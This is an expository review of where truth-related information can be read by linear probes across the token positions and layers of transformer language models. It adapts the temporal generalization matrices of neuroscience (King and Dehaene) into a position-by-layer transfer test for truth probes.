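# Where and when truth-related information appears across token positions and layers of language models

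## Background on token positions, layers and truth probes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or word fragment) is. To do this, it computes a long list of numbers for every token in the text at each of several dozen processing steps, called layers. Since about 2022, researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, on these numbers, and the probes can often distinguish true statements from false ones or correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers also study at which token positions and layers a probe can do this, and whether a probe trained at one position or layer still works at another. The results matter for using probes to detect false output, and they give clues to how the network computes truth-related information and passes it on.

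### The grid of positions and layers

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada." Software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. If every word is one token, the sentence has eight tokens, including the full stop. A token's place in the text is its token position.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends only on which token it is. Each layer in a stack then updates the vector at every position. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The Chicago sentence therefore fills a grid of 8 columns, one for each position, and 32 rows, one for each layer. Each of the 256 cells is a site, and the vector at a site is its activation.

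A layer changes a vector by adding to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe two additions per layer. For the activation h at position i and layer l:

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The feed-forward part transforms what is already at position i, without using information from other positions. The vector h(i, l) is the original token vector plus everything that the layers up to l have added at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and note that whatever a layer adds persists unless a later layer deletes it. This is a reason to expect a probe that works at one layer to keep working a few layers higher, but not a guarantee, because they also saw hints that some components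 delete earlier contributions.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and a head working at position i gives every position j a weight a(i, j), with the weights summing to one. It then adds to the vector at i a weighted sum of (linearly transformed) vectors from the layer below:

head update at i = sum over all j ≤ i of a(i, j) × transformed h(j, l − 1)

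The condition j ≤ i makes the attention causal, meaning that each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. At "Chicago", the model can use "The", "city" and "of", but not "Canada", which comes later. Attention is also the only way information moves between positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that components can communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream.

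"The city of Chicago is in the United States." and "The city of Chicago is in Canada." begin with the same six tokens, so the two sentences produce identical activations at those positions in every layer. No classifier can separate the true sentence from the false one there. Probes still return a number at such positions, which can be misleading. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that existing probes confidently classify tokens like "the", "city" and "of", which come before the sentence contains any claim.

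"When" in a transformer can therefore refer to position in the text, where "Canada" comes after "Chicago", or to layer, where layer 20 at "Canada" comes after layer 10 at "Canada". Information can travel between activations only to a higher layer, at the same or a later position. A result that the model first computes at "Canada" in layer 20 can reach the full stop in layer 21 at the earliest. When the model generates text, information can also travel through the tokens it writes. The top layer at the last position yields probabilities for the next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and that token enters the bottom layer at the next position. This route carries only the identity of the chosen token.

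### Training and scoring a linear probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs many labelled statements through the model, records the activation at one site for each, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from the activation. The classifier then has to label examples that played no part in the fitting. Marks and Tegmark hold back 20% of a dataset for this purpose, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, holds back 10%. The most common linear probe is logistic regression:

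p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The term w · h multiplies each component of the activation by a weight and adds up the products, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting chooses the w and b that make the training labels most probable. The vector w is the truth direction. Moving an activation along w raises the predicted probability of "true", while moving it at a right angle to w leaves that probability unchanged.

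A simpler probe needs no fitting procedure. It averages the activations of the true examples (μ_true) and of the false ones (μ_false) and takes the difference:

w = μ_true − μ_false

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint of the two averages

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use this difference-in-means probe and report robust performance from as few as 160 examples.

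Difference in means and logistic regression can yield different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark give a hypothetical case in which another feature, independent of truth, varies along a direction that is not at a right angle to the truth direction. The other feature averages out of the difference in means, which still points along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference, which separates true from false statements better but means that w no longer matches the truth direction. If the other feature varies far more than anything else, w ends up almost at a right angle to that feature's direction. The angle between probes from two sites may therefore partly reflect the fitting method and whatever else varies at each site.

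A probe that does well on held-out examples from the same dataset may still have learned something that only correlates with truth. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that a large Llama model assigns to the text. In the negated versions ("is not in"), the correlation is −0.63. A probe that detects probable text would therefore do well on the original statements but fail on the negated ones, so the more careful studies also test probes on other topics and sentence forms.

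The usual metric is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 2.1, 1.3 and 0.2, and three false ones 0.8, −0.5 and −1.4. The true statement has the higher score in eight of the nine true–false pairs (all except 0.2 and 0.8), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A probe with no information would have an AUROC of about 0.5. If every score changed its sign, the AUROC would be 1/9, or about 0.11, although the probe would still separate the two groups fairly well, in reverse order.

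AUROC needs no cutoff because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. Adding 5 to all six scores leaves it at 0.89, but a classifier with its cutoff at zero would then call every statement true and be right half the time. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reports a similar problem when a classifier was moved from prepared statements to sentences that the model had written. At its best layer, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 and reached 64% accuracy with the standard cutoff of 0.5. Raising the cutoff to about 0.88 brought the accuracy to 71%. The difference between AUROC and accuracy matters a good deal for probes moved between sites, because average activations can differ from one site to the next.

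### Three kinds of truth information

Studies under the heading of truth use three different labels, and each can first exist at a different place in the text.

Statement truth is whether a statement in the input is true. The label depends on facts about the world, so it is the same for every model. Marks and Tegmark restrict it to plain factual sentences and exclude strings such as "What country is Paris in? France", which in their view have no truth value. In the Chicago sentence, statement truth is first determined at "Canada". Marks and Tegmark mostly read activations at the full stop after it, because activations at the last word sometimes grouped by that word, so all sentences ending in "China" fell together whether or not they were true.

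Answer correctness is whether an answer the model generated is right, so the labels differ between models that make different errors. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked a model questions such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", let it write freely, and marked each response correct (1) or incorrect (0) by comparing it with a reference answer. They define the exact answer tokens as those whose change would alter the correctness of the answer, here "Hartford". In sampled text, these tokens are the earliest point at which the answer can be right or wrong, and Orgad and colleagues found correctness easiest to decode there.

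The third kind is the probability, before the model answers, that it will answer correctly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) define a model's expected success rate on a question as the probability that a randomly sampled answer is correct. They estimate it from 50 sampled answers per question for most of their models, so 35 correct answers would give a rate of 0.7. Information about this rate can be present once the model has read the whole question, and Lugoloobi and colleagues probe for it at the few formatting tokens between the question and the reply. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, had already distinguished the last two kinds. It defines P(True) as the probability that a proposed answer is correct and P(IK) as the probability that the model knows the answer, without reference to any particular one.

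All 50 sampled answers to one question share the same activations at the end of that question, so a probe there gives the 35 right answers and the 15 wrong ones the same score. It can rank questions but not the answers to one question. Orgad and colleagues similarly call the prompt's last token inherently inaccurate for error detection. This objection is weaker for their own data, because their model always takes the most probable next token and the question alone therefore determines the answer. The success rate for each question is then either 0 or 1 and equals the correctness label, so a probe at the end of the question is limited by how much the network has computed so far rather than by randomness in sampling.

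A probe that reads the end of the question may also be detecting how hard the question is in general, not just whether the model is likely to answer it correctly. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues could predict how hard human students had found a problem (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). One way to control for difficulty is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison early in a model's reasoning, before any answer had appeared. Across questions, the activations added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they still distinguished a right attempt from a wrong one at the same question.

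### Decodable information and used information

A high probe score means that a weighted sum of the activation's components predicts the label. It doesn't show that later parts of the network use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step reads, and such information could easily accumulate in a running sum. A high score also doesn't show that the network has information beyond the text. In a deterministic model the input fixes every activation, as *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, so a probe can reveal only how the network has arranged information that the input already contained. A low score doesn't show that the information is absent, because a linear probe can miss information that is encoded non-linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a non-linear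 probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones.

To find out what information a model uses, researchers must change an activation and observe the output. One method, amnesic probing, removes the information that a probe reads and measures how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the 2021 study that introduced this method found that probe accuracy does not necessarily track how important the information is for the task. Another method, activation patching, replaces an activation with one from a different run. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied it to image models that count objects and found mismatches in both directions between what probes could read and what affected the answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the positions showing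 the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer, although probes recovered little. Truth probes need separate evidence because they read statements rather than images. Early patching results from Marks and Tegmark link activations at the end of a statement to the model's judgement of whether it is true.

### What the early studies measured

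The first truth probes read only the last token position. Azaria and Mitchell took the final word of each statement and trained separate classifiers (small neural networks, not linear probes) at five of 32 layers. The most accurate layer was 20 in OPT-6.7b (71%) and 16 in Llama-2-7B (83%). On sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, the best layer was instead 28, a change they could not explain. They left the other words of the statement to future work. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, read the last token in the last layer by default. Their probe has the form of logistic regression but is trained without labels to find a direction along which the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question get probabilities that add up to one and are far from one half. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, covered all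 layers, but only at the last token of a question and its answer, and probed the output of each attention head instead of the residual stream. Their best head, in layer 14, reached 83.3%. Each of these studies fitted a new probe at every site it examined and compared the accuracies. This comparison can't show whether two layers with 80% accuracy share one truth direction or have directions at right angles to each other. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the probe from one site, unchanged, at the other.

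## How neuroscientists test whether a code is stable over time

Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier, with moments in time instead of layers. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Both take hundreds of readings per second, so researchers can train a separate classifier for each moment after a person hears a sound or sees a picture. A few studies had also tested these classifiers at moments other than the ones they were trained on. In *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, King and Dehaene (2014) turned this into a general method, which they called temporal generalization.

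### One classifier for each moment

In a typical experiment, participants go through hundreds of trials, each with a stimulus from one of two classes, such as expected and unexpected sounds. For a given moment t, say 150 milliseconds (ms) after the sound, the researcher takes the sensor readings at that moment from every trial and fits a linear classifier to predict the class:

score = w(t) · x(t) + b(t)

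The researcher fits one linear classifier per moment to the readings x(t), which contain one number per sensor, and scores each classifier on trials left out of the fitting. Each classifier is a linear probe that takes sensor readings instead of a model's activations. The scores form a decoding curve, which shows when the class is decodable. King and Dehaene mention a response-time experiment in which they decoded, in succession, the location of the stimulus, the required response, the actual movement, and whether the participant's brain had detected an error.

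A decoding curve can't show whether the pattern behind it stays the same. Suppose the AUROC is 0.8 from 100 to 500 ms. One group of neurons may have been active the whole time. The brain then has a stable code, meaning that one classifier can read the class at all these moments. Alternatively, ten groups may have been active one after another for 40 ms each. The code then changes over time, and different classifiers are needed to read the class at different moments.

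### From a curve to a matrix

To distinguish the two cases, the researcher applies the classifier from moment t, with its weights and offset unchanged, to the readings from another moment t′:

score(t → t′) = w(t) · x(t′) + b(t)

Training a classifier at each moment and testing it at every moment gives a square table of scores called the temporal generalization matrix. Each row corresponds to one training time and each column to one test time. The diagonal, where the two times are equal, is the ordinary decoding curve. Each row shows when the pattern its classifier learned is present in the brain. The axes don't have to be time, and researchers have since built the same kind of matrix over the layers of transformers.

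Every cell needs cross-validation, including those off the diagonal, where the classifier is trained and tested at different moments. Noise in brain recordings changes slowly, so a trial's noise at 200 ms resembles its noise at 150 ms. King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014) warn in *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds* that a classifier tested on its own training trials could therefore appear to generalize across moments without any information about the stimulus. They split the trials into ten parts, trained on nine, and tested on the tenth at all moments, so that no classifier was tested at any moment on a trial used to train it.

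Accuracy is a poor score for cells off the diagonal. The average sensor readings drift during a trial, in both classes alike. If m(t) is the average over all trials at moment t, the drift adds the same amount to every trial's score:

shift = w(t) · (m(t′) − m(t))

A large shift puts all trials on one side of the classifier's cutoff. If the classes are equal in size, accuracy is then 50%, the same as if the pattern had disappeared. King and Dehaene recommend the AUROC because such a shift doesn't change it.

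### Seven simulated processes

King and Dehaene simulated seven processes and computed the matrix for each. The simulated brain consists of generators, each standing for one or more brain areas and having its own fixed pattern across the sensors. King and colleagues describe a version with 20 sensors. If y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the readings in a trial are:

x(t) = y × sum over generators g of A(g, t) × C(g) + noise

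C(g) is the randomly drawn sensor pattern of generator g, and A(g, t) is its activity at moment t. The shapes of the matrices follow from this formula. A difference-in-means classifier trained at moment t, when only generator g is active, has weights proportional to A(g, t) × C(g). At a later moment t′ when g alone is active, its average score is proportional to y × A(g, t) × A(g, t′). The classifier works if the two activities have the same sign and ranks the trials in reverse if they have opposite signs. If another generator h is active instead, the score depends on C(g) · C(h), which is close to zero for random patterns over many sensors, so the AUROC is close to 0.5.

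In the isolated pattern, three generators are active at separate times, so the matrix has three separate patches along the diagonal and is at chance everywhere else. In a sustained process, one generator stays active, so every classifier works at every moment and the matrix has a filled square. In a chain, generators become active one after another, and each classifier works only while its own generator is active. This produces a band along the diagonal, which is wider when each generator stays active longer.

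In a reactivated process, a generator becomes active, stops, and becomes active again. Classifiers trained on the first active period fail during the gap and work again later, so the matrix has patches of successful decoding away from the diagonal. *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing*, a recent study of object recognition, reports a similar pattern. Decoding peaked around 120 ms and again around 200 ms. Classifiers did not transfer between these peaks, but there was some evidence of transfer between the first peak and a period from about 350 to 500 ms.

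Sustained, chain and reactivated processes can all have the same decoding curve. Take three periods and suppose that a classifier has an AUROC of 0.8 when its own generator is active and 0.5 otherwise:

| Process | Active generator in periods 1, 2, 3 | Decoding curve | Trained in period 1 | Trained in period 2 | Trained in period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained | A, A, A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
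| Chain | A, B, C | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 |
| Reactivated | A, B, A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 |

The last three columns are the rows of the matrix. The three cases differ only in their off-diagonal entries.

In an oscillating or reversing process, a generator's activity changes sign. Classifiers trained before the change score below 0.5 after it, so the matrix has patches below chance. King and Dehaene cite an experiment by Carlson and colleagues on decoding the position of an image. A classifier trained on brain activity from when the image appeared scored below chance on activity from when the image disappeared.

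Ramping means that the activity of one generator slowly increases. The matrix looks much like the square of a sustained process, but isn't quite symmetric about the diagonal. In the last simulation, the onset of the activity is jittered, meaning it varies from trial to trial. Different trials are then at different stages at any one moment, which blurs the matrix both horizontally and vertically and can make a chain look slower than it is.

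Real recordings often combine these shapes. King and Dehaene reproduce matrices from nine studies, and the same brain area can produce different matrices in different tasks. In the inferotemporal cortex (an area for recognizing objects), the code for object categories was stable during a simple attention task but changed over time while animals compared two pictures across a delay. A code can also become more stable within a trial. In *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance*, participants had to remember items over a short or a long delay. The code kept changing throughout the short delay, but in the long one it changed at first and then became more stable from about the midpoint.

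A low score off the diagonal is evidence of a changing code only if the scores on the diagonal are high at both moments. Otherwise the classifier may have learned nothing at the first moment, or there may be nothing to decode at the second. *All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation* uses a strict version of this standard, requiring each classifier to succeed at its own moment and fail at the other.

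### Noise and the direction of transfer

King and Dehaene explain the asymmetry in the ramping matrix by the signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the activity grows. In their simulation, a classifier trained on clean data and tested on noisy data did better than one trained on noisy data and tested on clean data. Training on clean data yields more accurate weights, although clean test data are easier to rank, which favours training on noisy data and testing on clean data.

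For a difference-in-means classifier, one can calculate both effects. Let s be the distance between the two class averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise. With 20 sensors and 25 training trials per class, and equal noise in all sensors, the AUROC is approximately:

AUROC = Φ( s_train × s_test / √(2 × (s_train² + 1.6)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 1.6 (2 × 20 / 25) is the contribution of noise to the fitted weights. Let s be 2 at a moment with a strong signal and 1 at a moment with a weak one. On the weak test data, a classifier trained at the strong moment has an AUROC of about 0.73 and one trained at the weak moment about 0.67, so cleaner training data help. But the classifier trained at the weak moment reaches about 0.81 on the strong test data, so transfer is better from weak to strong (0.81) than from strong to weak (0.73), unlike in King and Dehaene's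 simulation. A difference in signal strength alone can therefore produce an asymmetric matrix, and the direction of the asymmetry doesn't show which moment had the stronger signal.

Some researchers discard the asymmetry by averaging the scores from the two directions. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* does this on the grounds that the direction had no interpretable meaning in that study.

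### Training in one condition and testing in another

Researchers can also train the classifiers on data from one experimental condition and test them on data from another. If the same stages happen 50 ms later in the second condition, the band of high scores lies 50 ms away from the diagonal. King and Dehaene simulated changes in the strength of the activity, its timing, which stages occurred and their order, and each type of change produced a different matrix. They also cite recordings from rats as evidence that the brain can run through one sequence at different speeds. Neurons that are active in turn as a rat moves along a track repeat their sequence about 20 times faster during slow-wave sleep.

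The tutorial *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) gives the example of Isik and colleagues, who trained classifiers on pictures shown at the centre of gaze and tested them on pictures shown off to the side. *Sensory modality- and load-dependent changes across cortical working memory representations* applied the same approach to memory load, training classifiers in one load condition and testing them in the other at all time points. The code in visual and parietal areas carried over between load conditions.

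### The experiment with unexpected sounds

The MEG experiment by King and colleagues produced a clear example of each main shape, using two known brain responses to surprising sounds. One theory holds that the early response is a prediction error that passes through a series of brain areas, which should produce a chain. Many researchers link the late response to working memory, which should keep a stable pattern active and so produce a square.

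Nine volunteers listened to sequences of five sounds. In some sequences all five were the same (xxxxx), and in others the last one differed (xxxxY), which is a local deviation. To create a global deviation, the researchers made one kind of sequence rare. In some blocks 80% of the sequences were xxxxx and 20% were xxxxY, and in other blocks the proportions were reversed. In the reversed blocks, xxxxx was the surprising sequence even though its five sounds were the same. Because each kind of sequence was common in some blocks and rare in others, a classifier for global deviations could not rely on the last sound alone.

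The analysis used 780 trials per participant. The local comparison had 390 trials in each class, and the global one had 600 common and 180 rare sequences. King and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for each participant and each moment, using the readings of 306 sensors.

Local deviations were decodable for about 400 ms, with a peak AUROC of about 0.70 around 120 ms after the start of the fifth sound. But each classifier worked for only about 100 ms on average, and did as well as the classifiers trained at the tested moments for only about 50 ms, so the high scores formed a diagonal band in the matrix. Global deviations were decodable from roughly 150 ms until the recording ended at 700 ms, with an AUROC of 0.663 at 350 ms. Most classifiers did about equally well throughout this period, so the high scores formed a nearly square block. Before 350 ms, classifiers did slightly better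 at the moment they were trained on than at other moments, which suggests that the pattern was still changing a little.

The local matrix also contained a reversal. A classifier trained at 114 ms had an AUROC of 0.707 at that moment but 0.343 at 200 ms, so it tended to rank normal sounds as more deviant than deviant ones. If the pattern had simply changed sign, the reversed score (1 − 0.343 = 0.657) should have been as high as the original, and decoding should have dropped to chance in between. King and colleagues found that reversed scores were reliably lower than the originals and that decoding stayed above chance throughout, so they concluded that the reversal was partial and that a different pattern had also appeared. In their view, only the part from 150 to 450 ms clearly matched the simulated chain. The reversal has at least two possible explanations, which the recordings can't separate.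 Inhibition may have followed excitation in the same area, or currents may have flowed first out of the cortex and then back in.

The results matched the two predictions fairly well, though there were only nine participants. King and colleagues interpreted the diagonal band as a series of brain areas becoming active one after another. But the matrix shows only that the pattern across the sensors changed, which could also result from changing activity within one area.

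### Changing codes in speech and typing

To understand language, the brain must keep earlier sounds and words available while new ones arrive. Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, recorded MEG from 21 people as they listened to two hours of audio stories. The researchers decoded 54 features, grouped into six levels from speech sounds to meaning. They could decode all six levels at once from 40 ms before the end of a word to 230 ms after.

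Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025), in *From Thought to Action*, studied the opposite process in 35 skilled typists. They recorded some with MEG, others with EEG and five with both. The participants memorized a Spanish sentence and then typed it without seeing the letters on screen. From the recordings, the researchers decoded letters, syllables, words and context, using activations from the language model GPT-2 to represent the context.

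In both tasks, the features stayed decodable for much longer than any one classifier worked:

| Task | Feature | Decodable for | One classifier works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Speech sounds | 184 ms | 64 ms |
| Listening | Word form | 752 ms | 384 ms |
| Listening | Word class and similar features | 536 ms | 224 ms |
| Listening | Opening and closing of phrases | 1,392 ms | 720 ms |
| Typing | Letters | 1,100 ms | 280 ms |
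| Typing | Syllables | 1,400 ms | 320 ms |
| Typing | Words | 2,800 ms | 360 ms |
| Typing | Context | 3,000 ms | 780 ms |

The code changes at every level, but more slowly at higher ones. This order holds throughout for typing but not for listening, where the code for word form lasts longer than the code for word class. The durations can't be compared between the two tasks because the studies measured them differently. For typing, a classifier was trained at the onset of each letter, syllable or word, and the duration is the time between the points where its score is half the maximum.

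The table omits one listening level, syntactic state. Its classifiers worked for 1,600 ms, longer than the 1,250 ms for which the feature was decodable. Syntactic state features, such as how deeply a word is nested in its sentence, change little from one word to the next. When Gwilliams and colleagues simulated a brief brain response to syntactic state, the response appeared to last far longer than it did, so they advise caution about this level. The simulation did not produce this effect for the other levels. A similar problem could arise in language models, since a label that stays the same over many tokens can make a short-lived code look stable.

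A code may change while the information stays the same because this keeps overlapping items separate. A typist's key press lasted 103 ms on average, but the letter was decodable from 480 ms before the press until 640 ms after the release. The representations of several letters must therefore overlap in time, and Zhang and colleagues could decode up to five successive letters from a single moment. They also tested classifiers trained on the current letter on the letters before and after it, and found parallel diagonal bands of successful decoding when they plotted training time against testing time. Each letter goes through the same sequence of patterns, but successive letters are at different stages at any one moment. A classifier trained on one stage can therefore decode one letter with little interference from the others.

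Gwilliams and colleagues tested this explanation in a simulation, using a feature that alternated between +1 and −1 from word to word. When every word used the same fixed pattern, the responses to neighbouring words cancelled out at the natural pace of speech, and the feature could not be recovered. It could be recovered if two seconds of silence separated the words, or if each response moved through a sequence of three patterns. The simulation shows that a changing code could prevent interference, but not that the brain uses one for this reason. They also note that such a code resembles the position encodings of transformers, which mark each token's place in the text, but they did not test the comparison.

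A code can change over time without activity moving between distant brain areas. In *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026), Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues analysed recordings from two patients with eight implanted electrode grids, each 3.2 mm wide. The patients had tried to say about 20,000 sentences. Most grids carried information about speech sounds, syllables and words together, and the code for each changed over time within these small patches. A diagonal matrix is therefore weak evidence that activity passes through separate areas in sequence, although King and colleagues interpreted theirs that way.

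### Where the matrix is ambiguous

Some shapes have explanations that King and Dehaene did not simulate. Vidaurre, Cichy and Woolrich (2021), in *Dissociable Components of Information Encoding in Human Perception*, reanalysed existing MEG recordings of 15 people looking at pictures. They kept only frequencies below 10 Hz and split the signal into a slow component and an oscillation, mostly at 6 to 8 Hz. Classifiers trained on the oscillation at one moment scored below chance when tested 25 to 75 ms away from it, which is consistent with half a cycle of the oscillation.

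The slow component transferred well over time. When Vidaurre and colleagues combined it with the oscillation, transfer fell near the diagonal and rose again further away, which looks like reactivation, but neither component had this shape alone. The oscillation caused the dip, and the later rise occurred because information in the slow component faded more gradually. A weighted sum of the two components' scores accounted for about 97% of the variance in the parts of the matrix they examined. They don't rule out that brain patterns reactivate, but a patch of transfer away from the diagonal is not enough to establish it.

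Desbordes and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *Temporal evolution of Neural Codes*, a preprint later published in *NeuroImage*. They used simulations to show that different processes can produce indistinguishable matrices, and that a code can keep changing while transfer remains strong. One of their examples compares scaling, where the same units respond more strongly, with recruitment, where new units start responding. Suppose that at first only sensor 1 distinguishes the two classes. Later, either its response doubles or sensor 2 begins to respond as strongly as sensor 1. In both cases, the class becomes easier to decode and the early classifier still works.

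Desbordes and colleagues therefore propose two measures based on the weights of the classifiers. The first is the rotation angle θ, which they calculate from the cosine similarity. For two weight vectors it is:

θ = arccos( w(t) · w(t′) / (‖w(t)‖ × ‖w(t′)‖) )

The angle between two classifiers is 0° if they have the same direction, 90° if their directions are perpendicular, and 180° if they are opposite. In the two-sensor example, the angle is 0° if sensor 1's response doubles and 45° if sensor 2 starts responding as strongly as sensor 1, assuming equal noise in both.

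The angle can reveal a change that only slightly lowers the AUROC. Suppose the noise is equal in all directions and the class averages are four standard deviations apart. A classifier with the ideal weights then has an AUROC of 0.998. If the difference between the classes rotates by 60° without shrinking, the old classifier still has an AUROC of 0.92, even though the classes are now only half as far apart along the old direction. The corresponding cell therefore looks almost as good as the diagonal.

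The second measure, feature density α, shows whether the classifier's weights are spread over many inputs or concentrated in a few. A stable code in one sensor and a stable code spread over all sensors both give a square matrix and an angle of 0°, but their densities differ. An earlier study, *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy*, tested whether the code changed more irregularly towards the front of the temporal lobe than further back. It compared each electrode's classifier weight in one 50 ms window with its weight in the next, then calculated how much these changes varied over time.

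Angles between classifiers need care too, because a classifier's weights also depend on the noise. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* points out that raw weights do not give the direction in which neural activity changes with the decoded quantity. The study obtains that direction by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix, which describes how the recorded signals vary together:

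activity direction = covariance of x(t) × w(t)

If the noise at two moments has a different structure, classifiers trained at those moments can point in very different directions, even though the class changes the activity in the same direction at both. Marks and Tegmark described the same problem for truth probes, where noise tilts the direction that logistic regression finds.

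## How to apply the method to a language model

A transformer's activations are ordered by token position and by layer, whereas brain recordings are ordered only by time. A transfer test can therefore change the position, the layer or both. For example, a model could continue the prompt "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" with "true" or "false". If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the prompt has 12 positions. "Canada", at position 7, is the deciding word, because the text before it could still become a true or a false statement. The five tokens after it are the same for every statement in the dataset.

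### Building the transfer matrix

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect several hundred statements of this form, half of them true, and divide them into five parts.
2. Run each statement through the model once and save the activation h(p, l) at every position p and layer l.
3. Fit a linear probe at every site, using four of the five parts.
4. Apply each probe, unchanged, to the fifth part at every site (p′, l′).
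5. Compute the AUROC for each pair of sites, repeat with each part as the test set, and average.

With the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, the prompt has 384 sites, and the transfer matrix has 384 × 384, or 147,456, cells. Each round requires fitting only 384 probes, and the rest is multiplication. Fitting a probe per site is already routine. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), a study of instruction following in models that generate actions, fits 270 probes. But each of its sites is a component of a particular layer, and each probe covers all positions at once, so these probes can't show whether the code differs between positions.

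The first slice of the matrix keeps the position fixed. It is the slice most like the brain matrix, with layers in place of moments. At the full stop, for example, it is a 32 × 32 table. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) contains a table like this for a model's preferences. Its cells hold correlations instead of AUROCs because the label is a number (how strongly the model prefers something). Probes from any layer after about the 26th worked well in the other late layers, but probes transferred poorly between early and late layers.

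A second slice keeps the layer fixed and compares positions, giving a 12 × 12 table for each layer. In the remaining 130,944 cells, both position and layer differ. One can view these cells by picking two positions, say "Canada" and the full stop, and making a table with the layers at "Canada" as rows and the layers at the full stop as columns. If the full stop goes through the same stages as "Canada" but in later layers, the band of high scores moves off the diagonal, as with two experimental conditions. A reader who compared the two positions only at equal layers could miss this shift and conclude that they use different codes.

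### What the brain patterns would mean

Each of the seven patterns that King and Dehaene simulated has a counterpart across layers and another across positions:

| Pattern | Across layers at one position | Across positions in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Separate groups of layers each have their own truth direction, with nothing readable in between | "Canada" and the colon have different truth directions, with nothing readable in between |
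| Sustained | One direction works in all layers | One direction works at "Canada" and at every later token |
| Chain | Each probe works only in nearby layers | Each probe works only at neighbouring tokens |
| Reactivated | A direction works in early layers, fails in middle ones and works again in late ones | The direction from "Canada" fails at "This statement is" and works again at the colon |
| Reversed | In some layers, a probe from another layer ranks true statements below false ones | The same happens between two tokens, such as "Canada" and the full stop |
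| Ramping | True and false statements move further apart along one direction from layer to layer | They move further apart from token to token |
| Jittered | The model separates true from false in earlier layers for some statements than for others | The deciding word comes earlier in some statements than in others |

An isolated pattern across layers would need a special explanation. In brain recordings, information may seem to disappear and return because sensors can miss activity. In a transformer, the researcher has every activation, so missing measurements can't explain the gap. If truth is readable at "Canada" in layers 5 and 20 but not in layer 12, the model either encodes it non-linearly in layer 12 or computes it again later. It can't copy the answer from an earlier position, since no earlier position contains it.

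### Earlier uses on recurrent networks

Researchers applied the method to language models before transformers became dominant. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and updates a running memory. They examined how it tracks whether the subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. In "the keys to the cabinet are here", the network has to retain the information that "keys" is plural, although "cabinet" is singular.

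Giulianelli and colleagues first trained one classifier on all words of the sentence. It worked best around the subject and the verb and worse in between, as if the network had partly lost the information. They then trained a separate classifier for each word position and tested it at all the others. In sentences where the LSTM preferred the correct verb form, the classifiers from positions 1 to 5 were about as accurate at each other's positions as at their own, but transfer to and from the subject (position 0) was poor. They concluded that the network uses at least two codes, a short-lived one around the subject and a longer-lasting one for the words that follow, which the single classifier had not separated.

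They also built a matrix across the network's components and found that the representations in the memory cell and the hidden state of the upper layer were similar. An LSTM's memory cell carries information from word to word by default, so a code that stays stable across positions may show only that nothing has erased the information. The same caution applies to a code that stays stable across the layers of a transformer.

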